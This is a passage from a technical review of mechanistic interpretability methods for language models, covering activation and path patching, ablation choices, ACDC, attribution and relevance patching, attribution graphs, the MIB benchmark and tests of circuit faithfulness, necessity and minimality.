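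Running both directions helps tell these cases apart. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the three rows of the table OR, AND and ADDER gates. They run a circuit search in each direction and compare the connections each search keeps. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together.

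The labels depend on the two searches being equally strict. If one search keeps too few connections, some ADDER gates look like AND or OR gates. Chen and colleagues also point out that most circuit-discovery methods use only noising, so they tend to miss some or all of a set of redundant paths. This could be a serious omission for safety work, since disabling one path to a harmful behaviour may leave its backup working.

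### Noise, token swaps and readouts

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt with random noise, which is convenient because it needs no second prompt. The main alternative is to swap the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was not prominent with swaps. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swaps. The strong concentration that Meng and colleagues reported therefore depends partly on how they corrupted the input.

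Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that real text never produces. They examined this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task, which is called indirect object identification. The circuit's "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to into the output. On clean prompts, their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.58.

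The swap replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" became the correct ending, and the name movers attended to "John" instead. Noise on the second "John" split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that control where the name movers attend, the gap in the logit difference closed fully under swaps (1.04) but only about halfway under noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the name movers as well as hiding who gave the book. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also does not always exaggerate the peaks, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave sharper ones.

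The readout also changed how the effect was distributed across tokens. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. Under swaps, this ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. Under noise, it fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when they measured the logit difference.

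Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score. In the swapped run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant a drop of about 0.027. Head 10 of layer 11 caused a drop of 0.022, so it was detected using the logit difference but not using probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both heads.

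Researchers must also choose how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that joint patches gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. A joint patch may be the only way to detect layers that work together, but its effect can only be attributed to the group as a whole.

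Zhang and Nanda recommend using token swaps wherever possible, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before groups of layers. They tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their measurements do not show how these choices affect noising.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, partly because components contribute additively to logits. A head that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference does not show which answer's logit moved, and this matters most in denoising. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that breaks the model brings the two answers' logits closer together. In the Sydney example, a patch that left "Yes" and "No" equally likely would move the readout from −2.0 to 0 and score 0.4 without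 restoring anything.

Their other main advice is about choosing the corrupted prompt, because patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two inputs. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that track the language, and may miss factual recall completely if both sentences use the same components for it. In the Sydney example, a component that represents "this is a yes-or-no question" would score zero even if the model needed it to answer.

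Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompt pairs that differ only narrowly when searching for components. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it at once, on a varied set of prompts, and checking that the model still shows the behaviour.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An experimenter who ablates a component still has to put some value in its place, and the choice determines what the experiment removes.

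| Replacement value | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | The component may never output zero on real text |
| Mean over many inputs | Whatever varies from input to input | The average may match no real input |
| Activation from one other input (resample) | Whatever is particular to this input | The result depends on which input the experimenter draws |
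| Activation from the matched contrast prompt | Only what differs within the pair | It misses components that handle what the prompts share |

Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network. A neuron might sit near 4 on almost all text and reach 5 on the prompt under study. Only the extra 1 carries information about this prompt, but setting the neuron to zero removes all 5. The later layers were trained with the constant 4 present, so removing it may break the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Mean ablation would keep the 4. The data used to compute the mean also matter, because an average over questions keeps whatever all questions share, while an average over general text does not.

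Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one the model produced on another input, so the component stays within its normal range. If that input is the matched contrast prompt, resample ablation is the same operation as noising. Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and recall. Contrast prompts find components tied to one specific difference, but they miss others that the task needs, and they work best for two-way contrasts. Zero and mean ablation can reveal any component the task depends on, but they also disturb unrelated information. For refusal, mean ablation might flag a head that the model needs to write grammatical English, while a well-matched pair of harmful and harmless requests would not flag it.

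### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later part of the model. Path patching changes what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, and leaves the sender's other connections as they were. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the circuit for indirect object identification, uses path patching in many of its experiments and describes the steps in an appendix.

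The experimenter first runs both prompts and stores the activations. She then reruns the clean prompt, giving the sender its corrupted value and freezing the other heads at their clean values, and records the receiver's resulting activation. Finally, she runs the clean prompt again, setting only the receiver to the recorded value. Any change in the readout must have come through the connection from sender to receiver. If she picks the final residual stream as the receiver, she measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

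That study recomputed the MLP blocks instead of freezing them, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through MLP blocks.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the answer only through head B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching either head changes the answer in both arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

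*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a formal way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located in a model. It also extends the technique to any number of paths, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. An experimenter can corrupt every path that a hypothesis leaves out and check whether the behaviour survives. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, it survives if three connections stay clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising requires restoring only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes on the right information by itself.

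### Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Many safety-relevant behaviours appear or change when developers fine-tune a model. To find where the change takes effect, an experimenter can run the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copy activations between them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. The normalised effect is calculated as before, except that the fine-tuned model's run replaces the clean run and the base model's run replaces the corrupted run. Both models need the same architecture so that each head in one has a counterpart in the other.

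The study examined entity tracking, which is keeping track of what a text has said about different things. Two fine-tuned models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did this better than the base model Llama-7B, but used the same mechanism with some additional components. Copying the outputs of the "Value Fetcher" heads alone from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to raise it to their level.

This experiment needs no corrupted prompt, so it suits behaviours that are hard to switch off by changing a few words. However, the experimenter has less control over the contrast, because the two models differ in everything that fine-tuning changed, whereas a pair of prompts can differ in one chosen respect. If fine-tuning made a model flatter users more and use more bullet points, a patch may transfer both changes. The result also does not show whether fine-tuning improved the Value Fetcher heads themselves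 or the information that earlier components send them.

### Where a signal acts and where training stored it

Meng and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tried to find where a model's weights store facts. Their patches showed where restoring an activation recovers a fact, but not where the weights store it. They then edited the weights of one middle MLP block and found that they could insert new facts there. But they also conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a block can store a fact, but the original may be stored elsewhere.

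Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, a preprint from April, test storage by copying weights instead of activations. They take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, give both the same prompt, and move one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model:

$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $c$ is a head or a neuron and $F$ is the readout. A copied activation reflects the tuned model's computation up to that point, whereas copied weights act on inputs computed by the base model. If fine-tuning left a head's weights unchanged, its weight-patching effect is exactly zero, even if changes in its inputs give it a high activation-patching score.

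The researchers studied how a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole reply in capital letters or using no commas. No single token shows whether the model is following such an instruction, so they measured how closely its internal state matched a direction, defined as the average difference between its internal states on prompts with and without the instruction.

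On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but copying the tuned versions of those heads into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance more, and copying in their tuned versions recovered much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons carry what training added and that the heads gather and route the resulting signal.

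They then traced which neurons fed into the 20 highest-ranked heads. Averaged over six tasks, weight patching had also found 35% of these neurons, and 54% of those feeding the best-matching head. The general division between heads and neurons held across the tasks, though the particular components mostly differed. In an atlas, a head with a large patching effect may therefore be a good place to monitor or block a behaviour but a poor place to look for the weights that fine-tuning changed.

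The evidence covers only six tasks, those for which the researchers could extract a reliable direction, and "source" here means only the source of the difference between two particular models. The comparison may also favour neurons, because weight patching moved all of a neuron's own weights but only two of a head's four matrices. The researchers left out the other two because some models share them between heads. Like denoising, patching one component at a time misses weight changes that work only together, since each would score zero alone. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such interactions. Removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

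Computing time is another obstacle. An exact test of every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate takes 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons are also in the exact test's top 1,000.

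## Circuits and the algorithms that find them

Patching components one at a time produces a list of components with scores. A circuit is a subgraph, so it also includes the edges between components. In a transformer, the edge from head A to head B is A's contribution to B's input from the residual stream.

To test a circuit, the experimenter ablates every edge outside it, for example by substituting the edge's value on a corrupted prompt, and checks whether the readout stays close to the full model's.

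A list of important components would not support this test, because its scores measure each component while the rest of the model works normally. The list also omits the connections between components, which matter for interventions. Blocking a later head removes all of an earlier head's effect only if the earlier head has no other route to the output.

### A circuit found by hand

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. To find the heads that carry out this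 rule, the researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching, with corrupted sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original ones.

The researchers started with the heads that write directly to the output. Two heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10, called the name movers, did the most to raise the correct name's score. The researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the correct name's score, which may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

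Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something has to direct them to "Mary". To find it, the researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. This singled out four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John". Corrupting them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers named them S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

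The S-inhibition heads use a signal that "John" is repeated, which comes from two kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction heads rely on an earlier head that marks "went" as the word after "John". When "John" appears again, the induction heads attend to the word with that mark. Both kinds of head mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much.

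The researchers then switched off all the name movers to check that they had found them all, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, which then had 26 heads and included 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It failed a harder test of whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads. An automated search found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, so the model can use components that the circuit omits. The circuit also covers only attention heads. The researchers did not ablate any MLP blocks, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

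The map did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the circuit relies on spotting duplicates, repeating both names should cause errors. When "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last sentence, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". The paper concedes that, with enough effort, someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

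### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow behind hand-made circuits as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide what counts as a component, and then patch repeatedly to strip away whatever the behaviour does not need. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates the third step:

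1. Start with the full graph and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and give it the value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and those of the pruned graph. If removing the edge raises it by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
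4. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain form the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's approximately 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five component types in the circuit those researchers had identified.

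The main drawback is that each edge needs its own test, so a single search can take tens of thousands of runs over the set of prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which makes the method impractical for large models.

ACDC also tends to miss redundant paths because it uses only noising. If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour and ACDC tests A's edge first, it finds no loss and deletes the edge. B is then essential, so its edge stays. Testing B first would have kept A's edge instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed their results. The choice of ablation also mattered on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, where ACDC performed poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

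### Attribution patching and its edge version

Attribution patching avoids running a separate test for each component. It estimates every patching effect from the gradient, which measures how much the readout would change if an activation moved by a tiny amount:

$$\hat{E}(c) = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation of component $c$ and $m$ is the readout. If the readout rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and patching would lower the activation by 2, the estimate is −1. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients, however many components the model has.

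Edge attribution patching, or EAP, does the same for connections. The input to a component $v$ is a sum, so corrupting only the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes that input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. The estimated effect is therefore

$$\hat{E}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The same three passes provide all the output changes and gradients, so the researcher only has to multiply them in pairs and keep the edges with the highest scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) credits attribution patching to Neel Nanda and its edge version to Aaquib Syed and colleagues.

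Both methods assume that the readout changes linearly with the activation, and this assumption can fail badly. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.006.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an effect completely. Suppose, for example, that the readout is $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with the activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

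Exact patching changes the readout from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. At $a = 3$ the curve is flat and the gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$. Because of this saturation problem, the component would drop off the list even though removing it destroys the behaviour.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from 3 to 0. The gradient is 0 for the two thirds of the path above 1 and 1 for the remaining third, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is $(0 - 3) \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$, which is correct. In practice, the computer samples the gradient at only a few points. With five equally spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0), only the first lies below 1, and the estimate is −0.6. With ten points it is −0.9.

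EAP-IG combines this averaging with edge attribution patching, and the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tests two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. With five blends, it takes about five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model instead. It has to do this separately for each layer, so a 32-layer model with five blends per layer needs 160 blends in total.

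The version that takes less compute averages the gradient over the blends, then multiplies by the total change in the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this is accurate only if the activation changes in roughly equal steps as the prompts blend. In the example above, suppose the activation stays below 1 for the first four of five blends and jumps to 3 at the last. The average gradient is then 4/5 and the estimate is −2.4, more than twice the true effect.

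### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call RelP, uses the same three passes as attribution patching but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output among its inputs by fixed rules. The rules treat the nonlinear part of each operation as a constant, such as an attention head's weights from the clean run or the scaling factor in normalisation. When two signals multiply each other, as in the gated MLP blocks of many recent models, each receives half the credit, because the total would otherwise double.

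For the saturated readout, the same idea means writing $\min(a, 1)$ as $a$ times a factor, which is 1/3 at $a = 3$. With that factor held constant, moving the activation from 3 to 0 gives $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$, which is the correct effect and is calculated from a single point. However, if the corrupted activation were 2, the rule would give about −0.33, while the true effect would be 0.

Relevance patching reached a correlation of 0.956 in the GPT-2 Large test where attribution patching reached 0.006. It also did better across seven other models, with larger gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream than for attention outputs. Users must choose suitable rules for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with matched prompts and single-token readouts, so its accuracy on free-form replies is unknown.

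### Detecting and correcting bad estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask which estimates a researcher should distrust. They write the error of attribution patching as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes. The first term measures how much the readout curves in the direction of the patch. The computer can obtain it with one extra backward pass, without building the whole table.

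Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the later layers that process the patched activation, not from the component's own nonlinearity, such as the bend in an MLP neuron's response. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

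To correct the estimate, they add the curvature term, and they divide its size by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the omitted curvature could be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects duplicate names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

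The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The multi-step version divides the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
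| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The gains vary widely. According to the paper's text, a single correction cuts the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but the cuts in its main results table range from about 4% to 92%, and in Pythia-410M the error doubled. On factual completion, a single correction cut the error by about 17% in Gemma-2-2B and 14% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only about 4–6% in the other three models. Those prompts were corrupted with a random word, which may push activations further than a carefully chosen replacement would. Researchers who use these estimates still need to confirm the top candidates with exact patching.

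The correction also cannot fix the saturated example in one step, because the curve is flat at $a = 3$ and its gradient and curvature are both zero there. Zhang and Wang flag any component with an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, which would at least identify the problem. Five steps would give −0.6, the same as integrated gradients with five points.

With equal compute, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients tied in seven of nine comparisons, and the correction did better in the other two. Zhang and Wang describe integrated gradients as infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters, at about 25 days per task on one graphics card. That figure applies to a version that handles each head separately. EAP-IG handles all the edges together, and the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues includes results for it on Llama-3.1-8B.

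### Circuits made of neurons

Heads and MLP blocks are large units, but most researchers have assumed that single neurons are too messy to use instead. Results on small models supported this. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 sparse-autoencoder features to explain most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the wrong values for the neurons. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Many studies used the values after this multiplication, where a single coordinate no longer corresponds to a neuron. Using the activations from before the multiplication made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching from integrated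 gradients to relevance patching closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features, and required a tenth as many backward passes.

Their main test was also subject–verb agreement. The model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, counting each one separately at each token position. About 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores.

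The connections were much less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to retain 80% of the behaviour. The graph also contains no attention heads, although only attention can carry information from the subject to the position of the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit in Pythia-1B that includes this step. It has 18 neurons, some of which favour the wrong verb form, and one attention head. That head, head 7 of layer 13, carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The circuit does not cover the first MLP block at the subject, which the study had to leave intact because ablating it broke the model altogether.

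Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method returned 257 neurons. By hand, they selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing a group labelled "state" did not change the top answer. Intervening on one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These interventions support the roles of particular neurons, but they do not show what the 234 unselected neurons do.

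### Attribution graphs over learned features

An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt, using learned features as nodes. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, as a sum of a few features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks.

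The researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks to get a replacement model. They then run a prompt and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model. With these fixed, each feature affects later features linearly, so the direct effect of one on another is simple to compute. The resulting graph connects the input tokens to the output through the active features. The researchers prune its weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

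The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the replacement model needs error terms to supply what the features fail to reproduce. These terms appear in the graph as nodes without descriptions, so if a strong path to the output runs through one, the graph shows that something important happened there but not what it was. In feature circuits built with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

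Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". In the indirect-object circuit, this would hide the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. Neuron circuits traced with relevance patching share this limitation, but they have no error terms, because the neurons belong to the original model.

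### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most new methods come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, evaluates them with the same prompts, corrupted inputs and metrics. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four types of task: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

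Each method has to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. For each size, the benchmark computes $f$, the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. One metric rewards methods that find components that help performance. The other, the circuit–model distance, rewards methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including components that work against the right answer:

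$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges, and 0 is a perfect score. MIB also includes a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. For that model, the score is the AUROC for distinguishing edges inside the circuit from edges outside it, so higher is better. The table shows selected results, with figures for relevance patching from Arora and colleagues.

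| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B (CMD) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
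| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Relevance patching | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP is small. Across the 11 combinations of language model and task, the average distance is 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.075 for EAP. Without the indirect-object task in Qwen, EAP would be slightly ahead. Arora and colleagues call relevance patching the best method on the benchmark, but they tested it only on Llama, where it tied with EAP at an average of 0.08.

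Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, even though the other methods are meant to approximate it. It is so slow that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues used fewer examples for it, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, while the benchmark removes many edges at once, so a perfect estimate of each edge's effect could still produce a poor circuit. Methods that select whole components scored worse partly because the benchmark counts each component as all its outgoing edges, which makes those circuits large.

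MIB's second track tests how well different units match concepts such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's activations, which fits Arora and colleagues' case for neurons. Neither track includes refusal, sycophancy or any other behaviour that can't be recognised from a short answer, so the rankings may not hold for the behaviours in a safety atlas.

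Other research groups later submitted methods to the benchmark in a competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits: combining the scores of several methods, and discarding components whose measured contributions were unstable.

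## When a patching result can be trusted

Edge attribution patching keeps the highest-scoring connections, so it returns a circuit whether or not the behaviour has one. Accurate scores for single components do not solve this problem. Zhang and Wang's error bounds apply to patches made one at a time, and patching several components together adds an interaction term for every pair. Researchers therefore test the finished circuit as a whole.

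### Tests for a finished circuit

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit, such as the three heads and one MLP block of the invented atlas entry. Most of the tests can be defined with four readouts. $m(M)$ is the readout of the clean run, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the readout of the corrupted run. $m(C)$ is the readout when the circuit keeps its clean activations and the rest of the model takes corrupted ones. $m(M \setminus C)$ is the readout when only the circuit takes corrupted activations.

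Faithfulness is the share of the gap between the two runs that the circuit closes:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A low value means the circuit lacks something the behaviour depends on. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applied this formula to sentence openings that call for a person or a thing, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". It accepted the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

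Averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's errors. Suppose the full model's readout is 2.0 and the corrupted readout is 0 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's readout is 3.5 on one and 0.5 on the other. Average faithfulness is then 100%, although the circuit is wrong by 1.5 on each prompt. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead average the absolute difference between the circuit and the full model on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

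A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. High faithfulness is necessary for this claim, but a random circuit may be just as faithful if it is large enough. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with 100 random circuits and test whether it is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The hand-made circuits for indirect objects and for "greater than" in GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits as large as 90% of the model. In the animacy study, the discovered circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than same-sized circuits of random edges.

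Necessity measures how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit:

$$N(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit has low necessity if it can produce the behaviour but the model can do without it. For example, if either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing only head A has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0.

Completeness asks whether the circuit also includes the model's spare paths. The hand-made indirect-object circuit failed this test, which looks for the subset $K$ whose removal leaves the circuit and the full model furthest apart:

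$$\max_{K \subseteq C} \; \lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

The clean readout is 3.0 and the corrupted readout is −2.0. Removing head A lowers the one-head circuit's readout to −2.0 but leaves the full model's at 3.0. This gap of 5.0 shows that the circuit omits head B. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one, so researchers search for subsets that produce large gaps. If they find only a small gap, it may only mean that the search missed those subsets.

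A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. To test this, Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time and measure the average change in the circuit's score. To decide which changes are negligible, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of that path's edges, and use the change in score as a reference. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit were dispensable.

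Removing one part at a time can miss superfluous groups, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs it combines by exclusive or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
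| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

Repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ also outputs $x_2$, and removing any one of the three breaks it. But $v_1$ alone gives the right output, so removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not break the circuit.

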